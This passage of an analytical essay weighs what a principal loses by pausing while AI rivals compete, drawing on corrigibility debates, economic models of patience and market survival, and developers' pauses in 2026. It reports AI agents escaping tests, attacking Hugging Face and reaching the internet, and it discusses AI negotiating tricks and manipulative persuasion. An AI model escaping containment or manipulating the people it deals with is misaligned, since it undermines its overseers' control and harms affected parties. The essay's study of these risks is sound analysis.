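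If these results hold up in large systems, they answer Dai's worry about the switch but not his worry about competing. Hudson's transformation needs a goal to start from, and how well the corrigible version performs for Walter depends on how well somebody has put "flexible influence" into words. Nayebi's ranking might even slow Walter down, since an AI that puts low impact above its task may be reluctant to do what Gail's AI does to the region's ports.

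It also matters who controls the AI. Dai points out in the summary that an AI of the sort Christiano proposed would serve a mixture of preferences, from its user, its developer and perhaps the police or other government agencies, and therefore calls "corrigible to the user" very misleading. Walter's AI might not let him change most things about it, and if Gail's AI came from the same developer, neither Walter nor Gail would be quite the independent principal assumed in the story.

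### An alliance that doubles Walter's fortune

Different readings of "corrigible" lead to different conclusions in this invented case. Walter has £10 billion. A group of wealthy landowners invites him to merge his holdings with theirs, which would soon make his part worth £20 billion. In return, he must irrevocably pledge everything he owns to returning farmland to wilderness. He has never thought much about wilderness. The offer is open for an hour, and he is asleep.

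If Walter's AI is corrigible only in the narrow sense, its corrigibility allows it either to sign the pledge or to refuse, so long as it doesn't deceive him and he can still switch it off or alter it. If it signs, switching it off in the morning would not cancel the pledge.

An AI that does only what Walter would have told it to do will probably let the offer lapse, because he would have said he needed time to think. An AI that takes whichever action he would most approve of faces nearly the same problem. He might approve equally of signing or refusing if either were explained well, so the AI has to choose which explanation counts.

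Under the instruction to acquire flexible influence, the AI has to ask how flexible the new £20 billion would be. Let q be the probability that Walter will come to support the cause, and suppose that a committed pound is worth as much to him as a free one if he does, and a fraction w of a free one if he doesn't. Signing is the better choice when

2q + 2w(1 − q) > 1.

If money tied to a cause he rejects is worth nothing to him, so w is 0, the AI should sign only if q is above one half. If he would still get some use from the land, and w is a quarter, it should sign if q is above one third. If he would come to think the cause harmful, and w is minus one half, it should sign only if q is above two thirds, whereas an AI that counted only pounds would sign in all three cases, whatever q is.

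So the AI has to forecast Walter's goals even to follow the instruction that was meant to postpone the question of what they are. This is how Christiano's reading relies on preferences on reflection. An AI that was confident of q and guided only by Walter's eventual opinion might sign against his known present wishes. But Christiano also wanted the AI to avoid harms that its user would consider serious, and most people would consider it serious to wake up bound for life to a cause.

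The AI could also bargain. Christiano thought there were reasonably good ways for people who want only flexible influence to work together. They can split what a joint venture produces and then negotiate over its use, keep a vote that overrules certain uses, rely on a third party they all trust, or hold a lottery for control of the whole. They can also gather resources for a lottery to be held much later, leaving everyone time to become wiser and strike bargains before anyone knows who will win. If the landowners agreed to let Walter leave with £15 billion and no pledge, that would beat the original offer for any q below three quarters, taking w as 0.

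If they refuse, Walter falls behind in wealth because he is undecided. Suppose Gail gets an equivalent offer from people whose cause she already shares, and doubles her fortune while he keeps his £10 billion. His share of their combined wealth falls from a half to a third, and after three such rounds it is a ninth. Christiano worried that agents with explicit goals might form coalitions more easily, since they can write down a compromise between their goals, while people who want flexible influence have to agree on how to govern what they jointly own. He did not expect this to be a big problem, but the size of the disadvantage depends on how much such coalitions gain and on how good the alternatives are.

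Gail might be no better placed if she could ally only with the landowners, because a pledge to restore wilderness would also limit her growth. But she would know exactly how much growth she would lose by making the pledge, and her AI could answer within the hour.

### Choices that will not wait

Competition may force Walter to make early decisions about threats as well as alliances. Christiano had no firm view about how much a destructive minority could gain by making threats, but could imagine it being a big deal.

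A principal who hasn't decided what he values doesn't know what he would pay to protect any particular thing. If Gail threatens to fell a forest unless Walter gives her a tenth of his fortune, his AI has to put a price on the forest that day. It also has to decide whether to pay at all. A record of paying invites more threats, and a policy of never paying works best if everybody knows about it beforehand.

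Dai described a subtler negotiating trick. A rival's AI looks for a claim that Walter's AI can't consult him about and that, if true, means the rival would probably win a war. It comes to treat the claim as likely and waits for Walter's AI to do the same. Then it proposes a deal that greatly favours the rival. The trick relies on Walter's AI picking up the rival AI's beliefs along with its methods. Christiano wasn't sure he had understood the trick, but pointed out that an aligned AI would not literally copy its rival.

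Some ways of gaining resources put other people in danger. Suppose a new industrial process would double Walter's returns but carries a 1% chance each year of poisoning a city. Over ten years, the chance of a disaster is nearly 10%. He can't run the process now and decide later whether he had any right to, because by then the people of the city will have borne the risk. If his AI refuses to run it, he falls behind anyone willing to impose that risk. Christiano accepted that if people have strong preferences about how they acquire resources, the strategy-stealing assumption probably fails, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. He mostly expected the quantities involved to be small, but was not confident.

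Being able to change his mind can also hurt Walter, because it makes his AI's promises harder to trust. A commenter on Christiano's 2017 essay asked whether corrigibility would stop AIs from cooperating with one another. If Walter can override anything his AI has promised, no other AI has reason to trust it further than it trusts Walter. Someone agreed in a reply that an AI set up to enforce a treaty could not be corrigible to either party, and called such an AI a bit scary. It might answer to a court instead, but someone would first have to create that court.

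The same reply suggested that Walter could bind himself by some other means, such as a contract that courts will enforce, and then have an AI that obeys him manage his affairs within those limits. This keeps the AI corrigible, but Walter still has to make the commitment before he knows what he wants.

Walter can prepare for some of these cases. Before he starts to deliberate, he could tell his AI never to sign a permanent pledge without him, never to put bystanders at more than a certain level of risk, and never to give in to threats. The AI could then act while he slept. But each rule already partly settles what he values, and he would have to choose it without much reflection. A rival who learned the rules could also plan around them, for instance by putting a permanent pledge in every really good offer.

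### Persuasion, and intentions that run out

Under decoupling, Walter's AI competes on his behalf and the competition is not supposed to affect his thinking, but it still can through persuasion. A rival might persuade an undecided principal, and Christiano also worried that some values are simply easier to argue for. It might be easier to convince people to maximise the complexity of the universe than to convince them of something subtle and more nearly right. People with the simpler creed could then spread it by persuasion, and others could not copy the method. He thought this mattered more than the vulnerability of any one person, because it could happen before powerful AI exists. He had mixed feelings, since he approved of some of the arguments that had changed people's minds in the past. But if someone used brute-force search to find an argument that could turn a person into a maximiser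 of complexity, he would not conclude that the result was probably fine.

A reader of Christiano's 2021 essay on decoupling asked how Alice could know whether Bob, or Bob's AI, was deliberating in good faith or trying to manipulate her. The reader thought small groups whose members trust one another might still deliberate well, but mistrust would stop their insights from reaching anyone else. Christiano did not fully expect decoupling to be possible here.

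Walter's AI could screen what reaches him, but it would have to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones on a subject where he has no settled view. Its choices would also shape the view he ended up with. It could instead, or in addition, wait a month before acting on any sudden change in his instructions. That would make an attack less effective, but it would delay an honest change of mind just as long, and an AI that is corrigible in the narrow sense could not delay its response to the off switch.

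Another commenter on the same essay raised the case in which there is no intention for the AI to follow. In a strange enough situation, Walter may not know what he wants, and his AI may be unable to infer it confidently. Suppose a firm offers to run a copy of Walter's mind at a thousand times his speed, so that the copy can supervise his AI without slowing it down. Whether Walter would still be in control depends on whether the copy is Walter, a question he has never had to consider. To find out what he intends, the AI must ask him to deliberate about it immediately because of the competition, and decoupling was supposed to spare him from having to do that.

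The commenter expected such situations to become more common, because arms races draw in more and more of life, rivals look for moves that the other side has no concepts for, and new technology keeps creating options that nobody has an opinion about. He expected the human principals to be overwhelmed quite quickly unless something put fairly strong limits on the conflict.

An AI can sometimes leave a strange offer alone and keep collecting ordinary resources, as long as those are enough to keep up. If Gail accepts the firm's offer and gains a lot from it, Walter's AI has to match her or explain to him why he is falling behind, and either way Walter has a new question to answer.

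Christiano shared the worry about speed, but in the comments on the 2021 essay his best guess was that some people would take years or decades to decide what to do with their resources, and that agreements reached quickly, before they decided, would protect them from a huge competitive loss for moving slowly. He thought this guess was not very likely to be right. If it is, Walter's AI would not have to keep pace with Gail's while he deliberated, but it would have to negotiate well on his behalf at the start, when it knew least about what he would want.

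## How much a pause costs and whether the loss lasts

If no early agreement protects Walter, how much he loses by pausing depends on how fast Gail grows while he waits and whether she still grows faster than he does after he decides. The growth rates below are invented to illustrate how the loss can change over time, and are not forecasts.

### A pause that ends

Gail and Walter start with equal fortunes. Hers grows continuously at a rate g, while he pauses acquisition for T years and then grows at the same rate as she does. When he resumes, his share of their joint wealth is

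1 / (1 + e^(gT)).

A principal who pauses for ten years ends up with a 42.6% share if growth is 3% a year. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, he would end up with 4.7%. In both cases his share then stays constant.

| Growth rate | 1-year pause | 10-year pause | 30-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 49.3% | 42.6% | 28.9% |
| 10% | 47.5% | 26.9% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 42.6% | 4.7% | 0.01% |

Some figures appear twice because Walter's share depends only on the product of g and T, which determines how many times Gail's fortune doubles while he waits. One doubling leaves him with a third of their combined wealth, three leave him with a ninth, and ten leave him with less than a tenth of a percent. In ten years, her fortune completes less than half a doubling at 3% growth and more than four doublings at 30%.

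Christiano thought a one-time loss of this kind would leave his argument intact. The loss does not grow, but it can be as large as the drop to 4.7%. A secure civilisation might lose only a billionth of its future by waiting a year, but that estimate doesn't apply to Walter, because what he gives up goes to Gail.

He can recover some of the loss if the pause makes him a better investor. If clearer thinking let his wealth grow one percentage point faster than Gail's afterwards, he would catch up in 30 years after the ten-year pause at 3% growth, and in 300 years after the one at 30%.

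### A handicap that does not end

When Walter lived off his returns, his share kept falling even though he never paused. If growth is continuous and his rate is one percentage point lower, he has 27% of their joint wealth after 100 years and 0.0045% after 1,000. A small permanent gap in growth rates eventually reduces his share more than any pause of fixed length would.

Several of the disadvantages that worry Carlsmith are permanent, such as refusing a profitable but cruel strategy. The handicap from pausing for approval can be temporary or permanent. If asking Walter's permission lowers his AI's annual growth rate by one percentage point, and he takes 20 years to decide what he wants, his share falls to 45% and stays there. If he never decides, the handicap is permanent.

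### Patience and who ends up with the capital

Economists have closely studied one kind of permanent handicap, differences in patience. They measure patience by a discount factor, the weight a person gives to next year's well-being compared with this year's. A discount factor of 0.99 means that next year counts 99% as much as this year.

*On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) shows that if households have different constant discount factors, the most patient ones eventually own all the capital. A household with discount factor β adds to its wealth only if β(1 + r) is greater than 1, where r is the return on savings. If Gail's discount factor is 0.99, she saves until the growing stock of capital has pushed the return down to about 1.01%. Walter's is 0.98, so he needs a return of about 2.04% to keep his wealth steady. At 1.01%, he eventually spends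 it all.

Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved a stronger result for a version of this economy that Frank Ramsey described, in which households cannot borrow. The most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, so the other households' shares reach zero rather than only approaching it.

The result does not hold in every model. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin add newcomers who arrive with no wealth, and the economy can then settle into a state in which less patient people also hold capital. This is probably because newcomers need equipment to work with, which keeps the return on savings high enough for moderately patient people to keep saving.

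Patience is also different from decisiveness. A principal who pauses the use of their resources may well be more patient than one who doesn't. If Gail already knows that she wants yachts, she has a reason to sell some of her capital this year that Walter doesn't have.

In these models, people without capital can still live on their wages. That may stop being true if machines do most of the work. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality keeps rising unless somebody stops it, and most economists thought he was wrong about the past. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel ask whether he might be right about an automated future.

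One common reason for doubting Piketty is that as capital accumulates, its return falls and workers become scarcer, so wages rise. Robots that can fully replace workers would remove this check, because building more capital would also mean building more workers. A principal who came back from a long pause with 4.7% could not then catch up by working. Trammell and Patel also discuss the privatisation of returns. If the best investments are open only to those who already own them, Walter will earn a lower return than Gail when he resumes, and his one-time loss will become a permanent disadvantage.

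Wealth may not concentrate without limit, because governments can tax capital and share out the proceeds, and the rich divide their fortunes among heirs or give them away. AI weakens the second reason more than the first, because a fortune that an AI manages under fixed instructions to reinvest everything need not be broken up when its owner dies.

### Patience against accuracy

Markets might also reward people for being right. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) study economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event. They prove that discount factors and beliefs alone determine whether each trader survives or vanishes. A trader vanishes if her consumption shrinks towards zero.

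Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine the two factors in a survival index for a simple case, in which the same uncertain event repeats with the same odds:

survival index = ln β − I.

Here I is the relative entropy, a measure of how far a trader's beliefs are from the truth. If something has a true probability p and the trader believes it is q, then

I = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

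It is zero if she is right and positive if she is wrong. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

A yearly toss of a fair coin shows why. Gail believes that heads has a 60% chance, and Walter knows it is 50%. They have equal fortunes and equal patience, and each values every doubling of consumption equally. In the model, such traders invest in proportion to their beliefs, so Gail puts 60% of her investments on heads and Walter puts 50% of his. A claim that pays £1 on heads costs 55p, the average of their beliefs.

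If the coin lands heads, Gail gets back 60/55 of what she invested and Walter gets 50/55. If it lands tails, she gets 40/45 and he gets 50/45. Whatever the price, heads multiplies the ratio of her fortune to his by 1.2 and tails multiplies it by 0.8. One head and one tail multiply it by 0.96, so her fortune falls relative to his by about 2% per toss on average. The formula for I gives the same answer, 0.0204.

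Suppose Gail is also more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99 against Walter's 0.98. Her index is ln 0.99 − 0.0204, or about −0.030. His is ln 0.98, or about −0.020, so Gail vanishes although she saves more. If she had believed 55%, her mistake would have lowered her index by only 0.005, to about −0.015. Walter would then have vanished despite being right about the coin, and the market price of heads would have settled at Gail's 55%. Survival therefore does not prove that a trader's beliefs were right, because enough patience can make up for an error.

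The index has no term for whether a principal knows what his wealth is for, so in this model a principal who puts off using his wealth loses nothing if he saves as much as his rivals and judges the world accurately. But the model has only one good, which everybody wants and can always use, so it assumes the flexibility that Dai and Christiano were arguing about. Walter can't use it to work out whether a port or a political alliance will still be useful after he has made up his mind.

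Being undecided about facts does cost traders money. Blume and Easley find that when traders learn by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, and all of them start with the truth among the possibilities they consider, those who consider fewer possibilities do better in the market. Suppose Gail knows the coin is fair, while Walter begins by thinking every possible bias equally likely. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, his fortune is about 12% of hers. A stubborn third trader who put the chance of heads at 60% throughout would have done about as well, with 13%. After 10,000 tosses, half of them heads, Walter has a little over 1% of Gail's fortune, and the stubborn trader has practically nothing.

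Walter's losses from learning come mostly at the start, while someone with a fixed wrong belief keeps losing the same amount with every toss. A rival who considers fewer possibilities beats him only if the truth is among them. If Walter uses his deliberation to learn how the world works, he may fall behind a rival who guessed correctly, but he avoids the much larger loss from guessing wrong and never checking.

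### When mistakes pay

Investors who make mistakes can take a very long time to fall behind. When Gail has the higher discount factor and believes 60%, luck could still put her ahead of Walter, with a chance of about 31% after 100 tosses and about 5% after 1,000. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) finds that, with realistic numbers, market selection is "excessively slow" at removing investors who misjudge how fast the economy will grow. AI traders that placed many more bets a year might shorten the process.

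*Natural Selection in Financial Markets* also finds that if preferences differ even slightly between investors, an investor with persistently wrong beliefs can come to dominate. Besides patience, the preference that matters there is relative risk aversion, γ. In models like this one, γ also describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value to a person. In a growing economy, someone with a high γ saves less because he expects to be rich later, when extra consumption will be worth less to him.

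In a standard formula, a person's consumption grows at (r − ρ)/γ, where r is the return on savings, ρ is a yearly rate of impatience, and γ is higher for people who are more easily satisfied. If ρ is 1% for both principals, γ is 1 for Gail and 1.5 for Walter, and savings return 4%, her consumption grows by 3% a year and his by 2%, which is the one-point handicap again. If savings return 31%, hers grows by 30% and his by 20%, and he falls as far behind in 10 years as he would in 100 at the lower return. If Walter pauses use, he can avoid this by telling his AI to save as though he were never satisfied and deciding later how much is enough.

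When markets are incomplete, meaning some bets are impossible to make, mistakes can even be an advantage. Blume and Easley describe an overly optimistic trader who saves too much and comes to dominate as a result. She is making an error by her own standards, because the returns she is saving for won't arrive. But if nobody can bet against her, her error reduces her enjoyment while leaving her richer than the people who judged correctly.

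Risk can have a similar effect. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models traders who misjudge how much returns vary. If they do not affect prices, they can earn more on average than equally cautious traders who judge risk correctly. Eventually they are almost certain to hold a high share of the wealth, even though they take excessive risks and consume more.

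Suppose shares return 6 percentage points a year more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%. If someone keeps a fraction f of her fortune in shares, it grows in the long run by about 6f − 2f² points a year more than the safe return. Walter's caution leads him to hold half of his fortune in shares, so he gains 2.5 points a year over the safe return. Gail is equally cautious but thinks the variance is half what it really is, so she holds only shares and gains 4 points. If they start with equal fortunes, Walter typically has 18% of their joint wealth after 100 years. Gail has taken twice the risk she would have accepted had she checked. But if she had thought the variance was a sixth of its true value, she would have borrowed enough to hold three times her fortune in shares and gained nothing over the safe return.

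This example illustrates Carlsmith's worry that careless agents may win while making mistakes by their own standards. But it assumes that traders don't affect prices, which can't be true of traders who own most of the wealth. As Gail buys more shares, she drives up their price and lowers the return that made her rich. Blume and Easley's models do let every trader affect prices.

Firms face a related problem. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) reports a result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner that a firm maximising the expected value of the dividends it pays its owners will almost surely fail at some point, whereas firms following other rules have some chance of lasting forever. The dividend-maximising firm keeps limited reserves because it hands its surplus to its owners, and a long enough run of bad luck will use them up. If new firms vary enough, practically all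 the surviving old firms will be ones that did not do the best they could for their owners. This result runs against the idea that competition selects rational behaviour. The paper traces that idea to economists such as Milton Friedman, who argued that firms that fail to maximise profits lose resources.

The dividend result suggests that pausing use has an advantage that the survival index does not measure. If Walter leaves everything in the business until he knows what he wants, it is more likely to survive than a business that pays Gail every year. The result also gives him a reason for concern, because the companies that last longest may be those that never pay dividends.

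All these models also assume that people keep what they own, so they leave out theft, conquest, and laws that a richer rival has paid for. They therefore describe what would happen to Walter if he were already protected from these threats.

### Growth that speeds up

Blume and Easley's theorem assumes a limit on the economy's total output. They note that their conclusions still hold if the economy grows slowly but may fail if it grows too quickly. Some people expect AI to cause growth that fast, because an economy that can build its own workers can turn output into more labour, which produces more output.

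A simple equation for such growth is

dY/dt = 0.1Y²,

where Y is a principal's output, starting at 1. The growth rate is 10% a year at first and rises in proportion to output, so it reaches 50% when Y is 5. The solution is Y = 1/(1 − 0.1t). Walter pauses for the first year and then follows the same path as Gail, one year behind.

| Year | Gail's output | Walter's output | Walter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
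| 1 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 47% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 45% |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 9.9 | 100 | 9.1 | 8% |

With steady growth of 10%, a one-year pause would have left him with 47.5% permanently. Here he keeps losing ground even though he does nothing wrong after the first year, because the growth rate keeps rising and Gail is always one year ahead.

The equation makes output infinite in year 10, so it cannot hold for long. Physical limits, such as the energy supply and the time a factory needs to build another factory, would end the growth earlier, and how it ends determines whether Walter's loss lasts. If neither principal's output can exceed 100, Gail reaches that limit at year 9.9, when Walter has 8% of their combined output. He reaches it a year later, and his share returns to half.

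But suppose that at year 9.9 they divide up something far more valuable than all they own, in proportion to their strength at that moment. Walter gets 8% of it, and catching up a year later barely helps him. A temporary lead becomes permanent if the leader can use it to claim something scarce before the others catch up.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) applies an equation of this type to whole countries. In this model, bigger economies grow faster, so the largest country pulls further ahead until it produces more than 99% of the world's output, without attacking anyone. Davidson calls the post speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

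Countries that trade grow together, so the relevant size is that of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and if everyone had the same AI, the other three quarters could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output at the start to outgrow the rest. A bloc that started with 60% against a rival bloc's 40% would have 93% once its output had grown 25-fold. Davidson thinks it plausible that a leader in AI would pass the halfway mark. Like Assadi, he points to Britain's industrial revolution, but he estimates that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

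The same arithmetic could favour caution. If principals who want to reflect controlled 60% of the economy, traded mainly with one another and paused only their use of resources, they would outgrow the rest. If they paused acquiring resources, they would give up this advantage when growth was still slow enough for them to keep it.

No country is self-sufficient, either. Making advanced chips takes many steps in many countries, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover how to do some of them. Davidson accepts that this would be expensive but thinks a leading country might do it anyway. If breaking off trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. And if output were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon make up the loss.

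The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the 20th century. AI might help them do it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies could earn a great deal by telling, say, German workers how to build better robots in German factories. Those robots would build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks a small group that had seized power might make that effort, as might a bloc of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips.

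A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expected much less copying, because once AI systems do the research, no human would know the important secrets, and a human spy could not join a company staffed by AIs in a data centre. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument is weaker if AI progress levels off while factories are still multiplying, because other countries would then get AI about as good as the leader's and have years to catch up.

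Walter also loses less by pausing acquisition if he can copy his rivals' discoveries. Suppose that half of Gail's 30% growth comes from better methods and half from owning more machines. If Walter can adopt all her methods on the day he resumes, a ten-year pause leaves him with an 18% share. If her AI keeps the methods secret, he is left with 4.7%.

Davidson's last objection is that the winners could go on to outgrow one another. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer a rule that nobody outgrows anybody, which would also protect Walter. Davidson doubts that the rule would hold, because the members of a bloc might share an ideology, use AI to make binding promises to one another, or belong to a single country whose government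 could stop any group from breaking away.

He thinks it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could do it. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to turn it into more physical capital than the rest of the world has, about $400 trillion, before anyone else caught up. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its factories and robots would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson had estimated that soon after AGI such capital would take about a year to double, but he later added that faster doubling seemed more plausible to him if AI had first rapidly improved its own software.

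In all of these cases the lead might still be temporary, because growth slows near the limits of technology and others can catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could keep its lead by claiming resources in space while it is ahead. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controlled the rest would have far more energy than everyone else. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of the solar system would make its lead permanent. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of output could claim more than 90% of the solar system. Moving first might give it a large advantage, but other countries would see what was at stake and have strong reason to stop it.

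## What AI developers' pauses and trials of competing AI agents show

Companies that build the most capable AI already face a small version of Walter's choice. Each can hold back its next model until it understands the risks better, but its rivals may carry on. What these companies did in 2026 is the closest thing to real-world evidence on whether those who pause lose to those who don't, though none of them paused to decide what it ultimately wanted.

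### A pledge to pause that became conditional

In September 2023 the AI developer Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

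Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the reason. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the precautions it plans to take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry, about which it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

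This is the reasoning of the first payoff table, and it comes from one of the players. It is still a prediction, since Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen and only looks likely enough to prepare for. The change of policy is good evidence that people give up a pause because they expect to lose by pausing, as Bostrom thought they might, but it doesn't show that a company that kept the pledge would have lost.

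Anthropic kept two conditions under which it would still delay, both for "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

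That leaves out the case Walter fears most, in which a careless rival is level with him or close behind. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. If it justifies going ahead by citing the risks others already impose, it must publish a comparison with its competitors. If that comparison plays a major part in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report.

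Suppose Gail and Walter both adopted this policy and neither had a lead. Each would match the other's precautions if it saw strong evidence of them, but neither would have to act first. When a racer gained only 2 against a pauser, mutual pausing and mutual racing were both stable, and a policy like this would leave them in whichever state they were already in.

Some critics called Anthropic's move from an unconditional promise to pause to a conditional one drastic. An unconditional promise matters most when it is hard to keep, because that is when rivals need to be able to rely on it. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy again, with its board's approval. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in Tech Trenches, a newsletter sceptical of Anthropic, repeats the newsletter's earlier description of another Anthropic promise, to slow down only if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has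 to be kept". Anthropic could answer that nobody would have believed a promise to pause whatever the consequences. The critics are right, though, that Anthropic's conditions require evidence about rivals that a company will seldom have.

### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic paused some of its work anyway, and so did OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

| Developer and dates | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|
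| Anthropic, February to June | Release of its Mythos model | About four months |
| OpenAI, August | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| Anthropic, August | Riskier training environments and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
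| OpenAI, from late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, mentions this incident and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Anthropic announced its own August pause in a post on improving its alignment and security.

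The September pause followed another escape, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training with internet access blocked. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described the training pauses and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as part of a general policy of pacing its models.

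In November, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long, expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei, its chief executive, said the company wanted time to improve the new model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The delay did not follow an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial". He wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

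Developers released new models while rivals paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's 11-day pause. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a website hostile to the slowdown, counts four Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, when Anthropic's pretraining should have been starting. Anthropic also kept selling its models and released two more on 9 November.

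OpenAI's sales also grew during its pauses, if press reports are right. Its annualised revenue was reportedly over $40 billion in mid-August, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. The rise of about 75% in less than seven weeks is so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing. Even if they do, the money came from models that OpenAI had already built. Any loss of sales from the pauses would show up later, when its next model arrived late or was worse than a rival's.

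For this reason the pauses provide little evidence about Walter. The companies paused training or release but kept acquiring money, customers and computing capacity throughout. Most of the pauses were also short. By the earlier formula, missing six weeks of growth at 30% a year would reduce a principal's share of a joint fortune only from 50% to 49.1%.

The companies that paused were also ahead of their rivals. A company three months ahead that pauses for six weeks loses almost half its lead but stays in front, while one that is level with its rivals falls behind at once. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos for four months comes closest to a real test. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the clearest report of a loss from pausing, though Amodei has an interest in showing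 how much his company sacrificed. In November Anthropic nevertheless raised $81.3 billion in what UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls the largest stock market flotation in history.

Outsiders can hardly check the November delay, because only Anthropic knew the original start date and decides when its precautions are good enough. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, since the company had already told investors in its October filing that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month, and a false statement there would be legally risky. The same filing warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Its shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the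 delay.

UA.News reports that smaller-scale research continued during the pause and would make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from building more capable models to safety and security work, and was moving over 100 more. This could slow the company for longer than the six-week pause, since the engineers may not move back in January.

One of Anthropic's new rules is closer to Walter's pausing for approval. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company now waits 14 days before using it for research on more capable successors. Safety research is exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, because it gives people time to study each model before it helps to build the next. The rule slows this research only a little while older models can do it nearly as well, but slows it more if each new model is much better at it than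 the last.

### Attempts to slow down together

Companies that fear pausing alone could pause together. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter warning that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask anyone to stop.

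Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, took up the phrase on 12 September. He thought that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, since nobody could say what to do with the time when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
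2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei expected the second to need government support, because some of the most useful agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Critch's boards ran into a similar obstacle in antitrust law.

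*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators as well, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace*. A few days later, however, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

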